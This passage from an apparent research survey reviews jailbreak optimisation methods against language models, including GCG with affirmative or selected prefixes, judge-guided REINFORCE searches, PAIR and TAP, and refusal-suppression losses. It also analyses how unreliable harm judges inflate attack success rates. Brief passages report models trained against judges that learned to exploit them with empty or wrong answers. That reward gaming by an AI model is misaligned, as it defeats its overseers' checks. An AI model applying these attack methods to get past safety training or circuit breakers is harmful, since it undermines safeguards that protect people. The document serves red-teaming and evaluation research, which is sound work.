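|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 42% | 73% |
| Llama 3 | 14% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 | 47% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 7% | 51% |

The rise from 14% to 80% on Llama 3 is also the main result in the abstract of Zhu and colleagues' NeurIPS 2025 version. The introduction to the 2024 version also mentions a rise from 16% to 70% in searches that changed only a suffix.

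The search method, intervention and measure were the same for both kinds of prefix, so the gains are good evidence that the choice of prefix matters. Selecting a prefix takes extra computation, because the model has to complete each candidate many times. It also requires a judge to assess those completions, so the target-string objective loses part of its original appeal. Zhu and colleagues used the same judge to select prefixes and to score the final attacks, which could have inflated the results. But the gains on Llama 3 were similar with the other three judges, rising from 15–38% to 82–84%.

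Extra search effort also became more useful with a selected prefix. Doubling the length of GCG's suffix raised the success rate with the standard prefix from 13% to 26% on Llama 2, but by less than 4 points on Llama 3 and not at all on Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2. With a single selected prefix, it raised the rate by 9 to 15 points on all four models. Extra search mostly helps to overcome direct refusals, which were the main obstacle on Llama 2. It does little to reduce incomplete and unfaithful responses while the objective stays the same.

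The responses also became more harmful. A language model compared each one with an uncensored model's response to the same request. The attacked models' responses won about 10% of these comparisons with the standard prefix and 30% to 50% with selected prefixes. But Zhu and colleagues saw no materially harmful information that was not already on the internet. Their results show that attacks can overcome more of the models' refusals, but not that these models have a dangerous capability.

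*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also tries to make the target less restrictive, and identifies two unnecessary constraints. The response pattern constraint requires an opening that differs from the way the model would naturally begin a harmful answer. The token tail constraint penalises small deviations late in the target, such as a different style of heading. The method uses the prompt to tell the model how to begin, and computes the loss on only the first few tokens.

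On Llama 3, the average success rate rose from 31.5% to 85.2%. Across seven other models given the same prompts, it rose from 18.4% to 50.3%. Most of this gain came from removing the response pattern constraint, which alone raised the average to 44.8%. Removing only the token tail constraint lowered it to 14.1%.

These results are less conclusive than the AdvPrefix comparison. The method changes the prompt as well as the loss, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new loss alone. The original attack's results on Llama 3 also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27.6 points over three runs. Yang and colleagues scored the responses with the HarmBench classifier, which had accepted many incomplete and unfaithful responses in Zhu and colleagues' test.

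*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) replaces the fixed prefix with target responses that are harmful and relevant to the request. It reports near-perfect success rates on four models, with a few exceptions. In the same comparison, an improved version of GCG succeeded on 89% of AdvBench requests to Vicuna but only 15% of those to Llama 3.

### Newer models

All these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, mostly small ones, which are far less capable than the models in use at the end of 2026. There is less evidence on newer models, partly because outside researchers do not have the weights of the leading closed ones.

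Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran the standard attack on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025. GPT-4o judged the attack successful on 4% of AdvBench requests and 12% of a set of coding requests. The AdvBench figures for two much smaller models were 40% and 63%. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to size, but the models also differ in developer and training. The researchers limited the search to keep the computation manageable, so a stronger search might do better.

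A fixed opening sentence may also be a poor target for reasoning models. GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its output no longer begins with the answer. Tan and colleagues also found that the usual check for refusal phrases was useless on this model, because its reasoning rarely contains them.

The opening of a response still matters in newer models. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that all the recent open-weight models it tested were vulnerable to prefilling, and that most were almost completely vulnerable when the researchers could try many openings. Allowing many attempts raises any success rate, and supplying an opening is easier than finding a prompt that makes the model produce it. The result is therefore better evidence of how well refusals hold up after the first few tokens than of how strong GCG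 is.

Developers can train a model to keep resisting unsafe text further into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard form of safety training with a version that proceeds in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe responses.

A model with shallow safety training can still detect harm deep into a response, even if it continues the response anyway. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that activations separated harmful from harmless responses more clearly as the responses went on. The separation was strong at inserted copies of the special tokens that normally mark the start of a model's turn, and much weaker at the tokens of the response itself.

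## Aiming at a judge's score for harmfulness

A search does not need a target sentence if a judge can score the model's responses. Geisler and colleagues turned this idea into a precise objective. They look for the prompt x with the highest expected score, which is the average of the judge's scores over every response the model might give, weighted by how likely each response is:

J(x) = Σ P(y | x) × r(y), summed over every response y

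Here r(y) is the judge's score for response y, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. Suppose a model refuses a request 70% of the time, answers vaguely 20% of the time and answers fully 10% of the time. If the judge scores these responses 0, 0.5 and 1, the expected score is 0.2.

### From expected score to probability of harm

A judge is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that 70% of the responses it scores at 0.7 are harmful. The score of a response is then the probability that the response is harmful, and the expected score becomes

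J(x) = Σ P(y | x) × P(harmful | y) = P(harmful | x)

Each term in the sum is the probability that the model gives a particular response and that the response is harmful. Adding the terms for all possible responses gives the probability of a harmful response to the prompt. With a calibrated judge, the model in the example has a 20% chance of responding harmfully, and any change to the prompt that raises the expected score also raises that chance, so the objective is consistent.

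In the previous section's invented example, the search kept prompt A because it aimed at the affirmative prefix. A search that aimed at a perfect judge's score would keep the more harmful prompt, B, which has an expected score of 0.30 compared with 0.03 for A.

The objective can be optimised without GCG. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) uses the same expected score but searches with a language model that generates whole prompts to fit a given response.

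### Estimating the objective from a few responses

There are too many possible responses to score them all, but a program can sample a few and average their scores. The average shows how good the current prompt is but not which of its tokens to change, because an ordinary gradient calculation can't pass through the random choice of each token in a response.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from scores for its own actions, has a standard method called the policy gradient. The program treats the sampled responses as fixed texts and calculates how a change to the prompt would affect the probability of each one. It then weights each effect by the judge's score for that response, so that the search makes high-scoring responses more likely. Geisler and colleagues use a version called REINFORCE. Reinforcement learning normally changes the model's parameters, but here only the prompt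 changes.

With only a few samples, raw scores give a noisy estimate. A baseline reduces the noise by comparing each response with the others. In the leave-one-out version, the program subtracts from each score the average score of the other responses. For K responses y₁ to y_K with scores r₁ to r_K, the loss is

L(x) = −Σ wᵢ × log P(yᵢ | x), where wᵢ = rᵢ − (average score of the other K − 1 responses)

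Suppose four sampled responses score 0, 0, 1 and 1. The first response's weight is its score minus the average of the other three, which is 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. The third response's weight is 1 − 1/3 = +2/3.

| Response | Score | Average of the others | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 |

Lowering the loss makes the first two responses less likely and the other two more likely. The search therefore moves away from refusals and towards harmful responses that the model has produced in its own words.

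*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows that subtracting the baseline does not bias the estimate if the samples are independent. The baseline for a response depends only on the other responses, so its effect averages to zero. In language model training, *Back to Basics* (2024) found this baseline much more effective than a moving average of past scores.

The baseline fails when all the responses get the same score, because every weight is then zero and the search has no direction. This is common early in an attack on a safety-trained model, when every response may be a refusal. Geisler and colleagues add a small constant to avoid this, roughly as if there were one more response with a low score. The weights of the real responses then become positive if all of them are harmful, and slightly negative if all are harmless, which moves the search away from them.

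The affirmative prefix is a special case of this objective. Suppose the program always uses one fixed text, y*, with a score of 1, instead of sampling from the model. With no other responses to compare, the baseline is zero and the weight is 1. The loss becomes −log P(y* | x), the original GCG loss. GCG can therefore be seen as estimating the expected score from a single response that the researcher wrote and the model may never give.

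### Which responses the search uses

Random sampling alone would rarely produce a harmful response early in an attack, so Geisler and colleagues use up to four responses at each step. The first three are a random sample, the greedy response, and a starting response supplied by the researcher, usually the affirmative prefix followed by the model's own continuation. Once the model has produced something harmful, the search also keeps the most likely harmful response found so far.

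The starting response has a guaranteed minimum score, so the search moves toward it even if the judge would have rated it harmless. In practice, the method therefore mixes the judged-harm and target-string objectives, especially in the early steps.

One run against Llama 3 shows how the mixture works. At the seventh step, the random sample was harmful, and the search began to favour it. Ten steps later, the greedy response was harmful too, and harmful random samples became more common after that. The affirmative prefix became more likely at first, then less likely because the search had shifted to other harmful responses.

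In some successful attacks, the model refused in its first sentence and then answered the request anyway. An objective that targets a fixed affirmative prefix could not have rewarded these responses.

### The comparison with the affirmative prefix

Geisler and colleagues compared the objectives by putting each into two existing search methods, GCG and projected gradient descent (PGD), and keeping the other settings the same. PGD represents each position in the prompt as a blend of many tokens, adjusts all the blends a little at each step, and converts them back into real tokens. The tests covered 200 HarmBench requests and five open models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. The HarmBench classifier judged one greedy response to each request.

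| Model | GCG, affirmative prefix | GCG, judge's score | PGD, affirmative prefix | PGD, judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1, 2 billion | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1, 7 billion | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5, 7 billion | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The judge's score did better in all ten comparisons. The largest gain, from 35% to 73% with GCG on Llama 3, is far too big to be noise in a sample of 200 requests, but the 5-point gain with PGD on Llama 2 could easily be noise.

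The new objective takes more computing time because it requires generating responses, having them judged, and calculating the probabilities of longer texts. On Llama 3, a GCG step took about twice as long as with the original objective when the responses were short and harmless, and about ten times as long when they were long and harmful. Geisler and colleagues also ran the original GCG for ten times as many steps on two of the models, using 50 of the requests. On Llama 3, the new objective still did better for most running times, so the extra computation does not explain the whole gain.

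A more serious weakness is that the GCG experiments used the same judge to guide the search and to measure success. A search guided this way can find prompts whose responses the judge wrongly scores as harmful, a risk that *A Coin Flip for Safety* points out for this attack.

The PGD experiments partly test whether the gains depend on the judge, because their search used a smaller HarmBench judge than the final test did. On the smaller Gemma model, the new objective raised the success rate by 30 points under the search judge, from 66% to 96%. Under the test judge, the gain on responses of the same length was only 12 points, from 58% to 70%, so some of the apparent improvement was specific to the search judge. Much of the improvement remained when the test judge scored longer responses, where the gain was 26 points. However, the two judges come from the same project and may share some errors.

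These results concern harmful content, not capability. Beyer and colleagues, who included this attack in their experiments, found that many such searches mainly reduce refusals and do little to make the answers more harmful.

### Where the improvement came from

Geisler and colleagues added the four kinds of response one at a time to see which mattered. The table shows GCG's success rates on Llama 3.

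| Responses used by the objective | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Affirmative prefix only | 35% |
| Plus a random sample | 36% |
| Plus the model's continuation of the prefix | 34% |
| Plus the most likely harmful response so far | 56% |
| Plus the greedy response | 73% |

Adding a random sample did not help. When the researchers judged shorter responses, it appeared to lower the success rate from 29% to 22%, but the ablations used only 50 requests, so the difference could be noise. The lack of improvement is surprising because the objective is defined over the model's whole range of responses. A likely explanation is that a single random response from a safety-trained model is usually a refusal, which the search can steer away from but which doesn't provide a new target.

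The large gains came from keeping a harmful response once the model had produced one, and from adding the greedy response. The final test also scored the greedy response, so adding it made the search directly optimize what the test measured. Repeated random sampling would better test whether the prompts had raised the overall probability of harmful responses.

A second experiment varied the objective separately in GCG's two steps, shortlisting token changes and choosing the best candidate. The objective mattered more in the second step. Shortlisting with the gradient of the affirmative-prefix objective worked well as long as the final choice used the new objective. Even when the token changes were random, choosing among them with the new objective beat the original GCG by a wide margin. This suggests that the judge's score could help search methods that do not use gradients.

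### Better prefixes and circuit breakers

Aiming at a judge's score and choosing a better opening sentence are partly alternative solutions to the same problem. Geisler and colleagues tested both on Llama 3, with and without a circuit breaker, using prefixes selected by Zhu and colleagues' AdvPrefix method.

| Objective | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prefix as the target | 35% | 2% |
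| Selected prefix as the target | 70% | 14% |
| Judge's score, starting from the standard prefix | 73% | 23% |
| Judge's score, starting from the selected prefix | 81% | 48% |

On the ordinary model, a better prefix improved results almost as much as the judge's score did. A tester who only wants a higher success rate on such a model might reasonably prefer the better prefix, because its loss takes less compute to calculate once someone has selected it.

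The judge's score made a bigger difference against the circuit breaker. With the same selected prefixes, the success rate was 14% when the search aimed at the prefix and 48% when it aimed at the judge's score and used the prefix only as a starting response. This fits the design of the defence, which can disrupt an answer even after the model has begun to comply.

Geisler and colleagues also tried starting from harmful responses that earlier attacks had obtained from the undefended model. The success rate reached 50%, but only on requests for which an earlier attack had succeeded. The abstract reports an improvement from 2% to 50% but omits this restriction and the better starting responses. The 23% figure is the fairer comparison with the original attack, since both used the standard prefix and all 200 requests. The defended model often began to stutter late in its responses, so some that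 the judge accepted may have been of little use.

### Judge feedback without access to the model

A tester who can only send prompts to a model and read its replies cannot calculate gradients or the probability of a given response. The tester can instead use a second language model to search for prompts. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced one such method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*.

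In PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt intended to obtain the requested content, a target model responds, and a judge scores the response. If the judge does not count the response as a success, the attacker model receives the prompt, the response and the score, comments on what to improve, and writes another prompt. The target receives each prompt without the earlier attempts. Several of these conversations run in parallel until one succeeds or they reach the query limit.

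*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which adds branching and pruning to PAIR. The attacker model writes several variations of each prompt, and an evaluator model discards those that no longer ask for the original information. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search. Otherwise, the attacker writes new variations of the highest-scoring prompts. PAIR is the special case with one variation at a time and no pruning.

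These attacks use the score differently from the REINFORCE attack. The attacker model reads it as feedback, and TAP also uses it to select which prompts to keep. The attacks don't calculate a direction for the next change from the score, so progress depends on how well the attacker model interprets it.

PAIR and TAP, unlike GCG, rewrite the request itself, which can change its subject. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of a request about cutting down a stop sign, which could turn into a question about repairing a fallen one. The target would answer that question willingly, but its answer would not show whether it would comply with the original request. In a test on a commercial model of the time, TAP succeeded less often and needed more than twice as many queries without its check for off-topic prompts.

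A newer method, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), multiplies a rewritten prompt's score by the judge's rating of how faithful it is to the original aim, so a prompt that has drifted from that aim scores close to zero, however fluent it is. Even a faithful rewrite can change the quality of the answer, and Nikolić and colleagues found that models lose much of their accuracy under some attacks of this type.

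These methods need far fewer queries than GCG. On a Vicuna model with 13 billion parameters, Mehrotra and colleagues report a 98% success rate for both TAP and GCG, with an average of 12 queries for TAP and about 256,000 for GCG. On Llama 2, however, TAP succeeded on 4% of requests and GCG on 54%. Chao and colleagues, who used a different judge and a different set of requests, report 4% for PAIR and 2% for GCG on the same model. The relative strength of the methods on Llama 2 is therefore uncertain. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the objective, because the methods also differ in their search, their intervention and their access to the model.

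### Testing the claim of consistency

Geisler and colleagues call their objective asymptotically consistent, meaning it becomes consistent as the number of samples grows. This also requires a calibrated judge and complete responses. A tester who wants to conclude from a failed attack that a model is robust also needs an adequate search. The experiments did not fully meet any of these four conditions, though the responses were nearly long enough.

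The HarmBench judge scores nearly every response close to 0 or 1. Such scores are calibrated only if the judge is almost always right, but Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that a majority of human labellers considered about one in six of the responses it calls harmful not to be harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) gives some support for scoring responses instead of prompts. It found that models trained to flag unsafe text were generally better calibrated on responses than on prompts when both came from jailbreak attacks.

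Full calibration is more than consistency requires. Suppose that a judge accepts a share t of harmful responses and a share f of harmless ones, whatever the prompt. If h is the probability of a harmful response, the expected score is

t × h + f × (1 − h) = f + (t − f) × h

The success rate measured by a judge rises with the true rate, h, whenever the judge accepts harmful responses more often than harmless ones. If the judge's error rates are the same for every prompt, the measured rate is wrong but the ranking of prompts is still correct. The ranking can go wrong when t and f, the rates at which the judge accepts harmful and harmless responses, vary between prompts. A search can then improve its score by finding prompts whose harmless responses the judge misclassifies as harmful. This can happen even if the judge has good average accuracy on ordinary responses.

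The experiments used far too few samples for the asymptotic claim to apply. The proof that the leave-one-out estimate is unbiased also requires independent samples from the model, and this condition did not hold because the experiments used one random sample and three responses chosen in other ways. Geisler and colleagues accept that their loss is not strictly consistent, but they chose this compromise because random samples take a lot of compute and the selected responses made the search more efficient.

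The changing baseline also meant that the researchers could not use the loss directly to pick the best prompt from a whole run. If all four sampled responses are harmful, the basic leave-one-out weights are all zero, and so is the loss. The same happens if all four are harmless, so the best and worst possible outcomes have the same loss. The researchers instead used a modified score that heavily penalises any prompt whose greedy response is harmless.

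Comparisons within a single step are more reliable, because the program scores every candidate prompt using the same responses and weights. It calculates how likely each candidate makes the responses already collected from the current prompt, rather than generating new ones. If a candidate would produce a new kind of harmful response, its score won't reflect that until the search adopts the candidate and samples from it. Collecting more samples from the current prompt would reduce this problem but not remove it.

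Response length mattered less. During the search, the judge scored at most the first 128 tokens of a response, while the final test used up to 512. A response can turn into a refusal or stray from the request after the first 128 tokens. Across the five models, GCG's success rates at the two lengths differed by no more than 7 points, and some were higher at 512 tokens while others were lower. The shorter responses were therefore a reasonable substitute on these models, although similar overall rates can hide changes on individual requests.

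The search was clearly inadequate in some cases. With the judge's score as the objective, GCG succeeded on 56% of requests to Llama 2 and PGD on only 22%, so PGD must have missed many prompts that would have worked. GCG also missed effective prompts against the circuit breaker, where a better starting response raised its success rate from 23% to 48%. A prompt's expected score does not depend on where the search began, so a sufficiently thorough search would have found the better prompts from either starting point.

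## What happens when the judge is wrong

A judge that occasionally accepts a harmless response does little damage when it scores one response per request. It does more damage when a program uses it to pick the best of many responses or to guide a search, because both methods favour whatever the judge scores highly, including its mistakes. The success rate can then rise even if the model's responses are no more harmful.

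### Errors that accumulate over many samples

The formula for repeated attempts applies to a judge's mistakes too. If f is its false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses that it accepts as harmful, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K harmless responses is

1 − (1 − f)ᴷ

If f is 2% and K is 50, the probability is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A model that never gave a harmful response would appear to fail on nearly two thirds of the requests.

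| False-positive rate | 1 response | 10 responses | 50 responses | 500 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% | over 99% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

Some attacks take far more than 500 samples. Best-of-N repeatedly makes small random changes to the characters of a request and keeps the response that a judge scores as most likely to be harmful. It can make 10,000 attempts at a single request, so even a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes a false success almost certain.

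The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is the worst case for a given average rate. Suppose the judge has the same average rate of 2%, but all its errors fall on a tenth of the requests, where it accepts 20% of harmless responses. Fifty samples per request would then produce false successes on only about 10% of requests. Real errors probably cluster to some extent, since a judge that misclassifies one harmless response is likely to misclassify similar ones.

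### Errors that a search makes more common

Sampling the same prompt repeatedly doesn't change the judge's error rate, but optimisation can raise it by moving to prompts whose responses the judge misclassifies more often. Suppose a judge accepts all harmful responses and 2% of harmless ones under most prompts, but 60% of the rambling, harmless responses that one odd prompt produces. A search that maximises the judge's score would rank the odd prompt above one that elicits harmful responses half the time, which would score only 51%.

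During the development of Rainbow Teaming, a method that evolves a varied collection of attack prompts, the search fooled its judge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a first-hand account from Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the method's researchers. The search initially aimed to raise the probability a classifier assigned to a response being unsafe. It found prompts so unusual that the classifier began to label safe responses as unsafe, and the collection filled up with prompts that did not work. The team switched to a judge that compares responses instead of scoring them one at a time. This judge was harder to fool, but the account gives no figures for how much harder.

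Later work in other fields suggests the problem is general. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) used language models to judge answers to school mathematics problems and trained other models to get high scores from these judges. The judges were easy to exploit, and the answers that fooled them were ordinary wrong solutions, some of which a filter for strange-looking text would miss. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program that rewrote prompts for software agents learned to fill every explanation with terms the judge scored highly, which raised the score but added no content.

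A judge's errors can influence training even when they are rare. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures how often a judge accepts various empty answers, such as a bare claim to be correct, before anyone trains a model against it. If a model gives such an answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts it one time in ten, only 0.4% of responses earn an undeserved reward. In the study's setup, that meant about one undeserved reward per training step and about 300 over the whole run. Models had learned to exploit a deliberately flawed judge after roughly 300 such rewards.

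The judge can also score a response correctly and still reward the wrong attack. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacker model with a rubric that measures how close a response comes to a maximally harmful answer. One filter rejects attacks that supply the forbidden content themselves and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. The output of such an attack is harmful but gives the user nothing materially new. A second filter rejects attacks that do not resemble plausible conversations.

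### Scoring the same attack with a second judge

If a search has exploited its own judge, its improvement should shrink when a different judge scores the results. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) has the figures to test this. Its attack, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), trains a language model to write prompts that get high scores from StrongREJECT. The table compares the trained attacker with the untrained method it started from, on 40 requests held out from training, with 512 attempts at each.

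| Target | StrongREJECT, untrained | StrongREJECT, trained | HarmBench, untrained | HarmBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 50% | 80% | 88% | 88% |
| Llama 3 with circuit breaker | 25% | 72% | 50% | 60% |
| Llama 3 with latent adversarial training | 23% | 45% | 33% | 53% |
| Model with continuous adversarial training | 23% | 53% | 28% | 53% |

Across the eight targets in the study, the average gain was 33 percentage points under StrongREJECT and 10 under HarmBench. Exploitation of StrongREJECT may explain part of the difference, but HarmBench had also accepted more responses at the start, which left less room for improvement on several models. On the two adversarially trained models, which had plenty of room for improvement, the gains were nearly the same under both judges.

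The researchers also had one person label accepted responses without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. After they corrected for false successes, IHO still clearly outperformed its untrained version, so the search had found harmful responses as well as the judge's errors.

The human check found the most striking judging error in the results for the untrained method. Against the circuit breaker, its success rate was 36.7% according to StrongREJECT, but fell to 11.7% after the annotator checked all 65 accepted responses. Nobody had optimised this method against StrongREJECT, so the inflation must have come from taking many samples and from the defence's unusual output. Two versions of Llama Guard gave high harmfulness scores to the circuit breaker's gibberish, and another judge, Aegis, accepted empty responses.

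### The human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety*

Released in March 2026 and later presented at the machine learning conference ICML, *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares judges with human labels on 6,642 responses to attacks. Its researchers drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench and put them to four open-weight models: two Gemma models with 1 and 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and Qwen 3 with 32 billion. They used five attacks:

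- plain requests, sampled repeatedly
- GCG with an affirmative prefix
- the REINFORCE version of GCG, which a judge guides
- PAIR
- Best-of-N

The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves, and hired labellers did the other 4,272. Each response received a grade from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and grades of 3 and above counted as harmful. A manual review of 90 of the hired labellers' assignments found 95% agreement on whether the response was harmful.

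The researchers tested four judges (Aegis, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on 2,746 responses, selected so that half were harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. Their accuracy also depended on the combination of model and attack. With plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time on Llama 3.1's responses and 58% on those of the larger Gemma model.

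A judge with a badly chosen cut-off can have low accuracy even if its scores put responses in the right order. The audit checked for this using AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gives 1. On Llama 3.1's responses, JailJudge's AUROC was 0.64 for ordinary GCG and 0.48 for the judge-guided version, so no cut-off would have made it useful on the latter.

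That 0.48 is consistent with the worry that a search guided by a judge finds responses that mislead it, but does not establish this, because JailJudge may not have guided the search and also performed poorly on the other attacks.

The judge's errors changed the apparent ranking of the attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate. It fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision for that attack, which is the share of accepted responses that people also considered harmful.

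The responses also did not become steadily more harmful as the attacks progressed. Human ratings stayed largely flat, and judge scores showed no consistent rise. However, the audit followed only responses that a judge had already accepted. An attack could make such responses more common without making each one worse, and the flat ratings would not show it. The researchers suggest that the ratings stayed flat because the attacks mainly break down refusal, and the model had already stopped refusing in the responses they labelled.

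### Hard cases and ordinary cases

The researchers had used the fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT to select the responses for labelling. They reasoned that most of the rest were refusals or other obvious failures, and that labelling them would have used up the budget while adding little information. The reported accuracies therefore apply to hard cases, not to everything a model produces under attack. For example, if 900 of 1,000 responses were obvious refusals that a judge always recognised, and the other 100 were hard cases on which it guessed, its accuracy would be 50% on the hard cases and 95% overall.

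The selection may also make the other judges look worse, since they are more likely to misjudge a harmless response if StrongREJECT misjudged it too. And it prevents the audit from measuring how much harm StrongREJECT missed.

The labels measured compliance and intent, not technical correctness. Malicious code that would not run could still count as harmful if the model had tried to help, so even the corrected success rates are too high as a measure of capability. The audit also left out closed models and defences such as circuit breakers, which could make judging even harder.

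Some recent studies report much better judges. In *RedDarwin* (2026), two people checked 100 responses and agreed with the judge, a general-purpose language model, on 95% and 96% of them. The judge counted 47 responses as successes, while the two people counted 42 and 45. These figures imply that the first person rejected five of the 47 responses the judge had accepted, and the second rejected three.

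Easy refusals in the sample cannot explain this result, because the annotators agreed with the judge on about nine in ten of the responses it accepted. The judge was stricter than most, counting only the top score on a five-point scale as success, and the annotators used the same rubric. The attacks may also have produced more fluent text than those in the audit. The check covered only 100 responses, so it is weak evidence of how the judge would perform on other models or attacks.

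Judging is easier when success has a visible effect. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) studied attacks on software agents and counted one as successful only if the agent's recorded actions met specific criteria. Its two judges agreed with human reviewers in 94% and 98% of cases, in samples split equally between apparent successes and failures. Every error was a false success, so about 12% and 4% of the accepted attacks had failed.

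A judge that agrees with human labels on a small sample may agree less often on a larger one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, developers adjusted a judge's instructions on 15 software projects until it matched human labels 80% of the time. With the same instructions, the judge matched only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 projects.

### Correcting a success rate

Multiplying a success rate by the judge's precision is the simplest correction. If an attack has a reported rate of 80% and people confirm a quarter of the accepted responses, the corrected rate is 20%. This is appropriate when an evaluation stops at the first accepted response, but too harsh when it has collected several for each request, since only one of them needs to be real. If k is the number of accepted responses to a request and p is the precision, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient,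 Transferable, Harmful* estimates the chance that at least one is harmful as

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If only 25% of the responses a judge accepts are truly harmful, and its errors are independent, the chance of having at least one harmful response is 25% with one accepted response, 76% with five and 94% with ten. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several accepted responses per request. Best-of-N's last place also depends on counting only one accepted response per request.

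The formula assumes that precision is the same for every request and that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge makes the same mistake about ten similar responses, they are hardly better evidence than one. Neither correction adds back harmful responses that the judge rejected.

A more complete correction uses both of the judge's error rates. The previous section wrote the measured rate as f + (t − f) × h, where t is the share of harmful responses that the judge accepts and h is the true rate. Solving for h gives

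h = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

If a judge accepts 90% of harmful responses and 20% of harmless ones, a measured rate of 48% corresponds to a true rate of (48 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 40%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with the two acceptance rates estimated from human labels. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the judge is close to chance. If the acceptance rates are 55% and 50%, an error of one percentage point in the measured rate changes the result by 20 points. The judges in the audit would often have been too weak for this correction to help.

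A judge's error rates on one model may not apply to another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are equally vulnerable, with a true success rate of 50%, and a judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, the judge labels as harmful 76% of the harmful responses and 16% of the harmless ones from the first model, but 90% and 30% from the second. They also cite a case in which judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare on other models. They recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each model and attack, which multiplies the number of human labels needed.

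### Choosing judges and requests

Using one judge for the search and another for the final measurement prevents the search from directly exploiting the judge used for measurement. This protection is weaker if the two judges make the same mistakes. In the audit, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, and averaging their scores did not solve the problem. Three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on responses that all the other judges got wrong.

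*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that if an attack stops as soon as its own judge reports success, that judge influences which responses the final judge sees. The final judge can reject a false success, but by then the attack has stopped and may have missed a real one.

Another option is to use requests that are easier to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* offers a set of 41, on which its judges averaged 70% accuracy. Some of this improvement may be chance, because the researchers chose requests that the judges had scored accurately and reported the result on the same data. The set may also leave out subtle harms. The researchers suggest that propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence, but a developer still needs to know whether its model will write propaganda.

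Most of these remedies deal with false successes, but judges also miss real ones. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that small changes to responses that left them just as harmful could raise a judge's false negative rate by up to 24 percentage points. Deliberate attacks on one judge made it classify every harmful response as safe. A low success rate may therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the judge did not recognise the harm.

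## Aiming at the model's internal refusal signal

A search that aims only to stop the model from refusing needs neither a target sentence nor a judge. It can suppress refusal in the text of the response or in the activations behind it. In both cases, the objective does not measure what the model says instead.

### Suppressing refusal in the text

Harmful answers vary widely, whereas most refusals use a small stock of phrases. *Don't Say No* argues that this makes refusals the easier target. Its loss has two parts:

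L(x) = L_affirmative(x) + α × L_refusal(x)

The first part rewards an affirmative prefix and gives its early tokens more weight. The second part penalises stock refusal phrases anywhere in the response, and α sets the balance between the two.

The method penalises a phrase with probability q by −log(1 − q). This penalty is 2.30 when the phrase has a probability of 90%, 0.11 at 10% and 0.01 at 1%, so the search gains almost nothing by suppressing a phrase that is already rare. The more obvious penalty, log q, would fall without limit as q approaches zero and eventually dominate the rest of the loss.

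On Llama 2, the new loss clearly outperformed the original GCG loss, whether attack success was measured by a check for refusal phrases or by the HarmBench classifier. On Vicuna and Mistral, both losses came close to 100% attack success. The new loss also keeps and reweights the affirmative prefix, so the results do not show how well refusal suppression would work alone.

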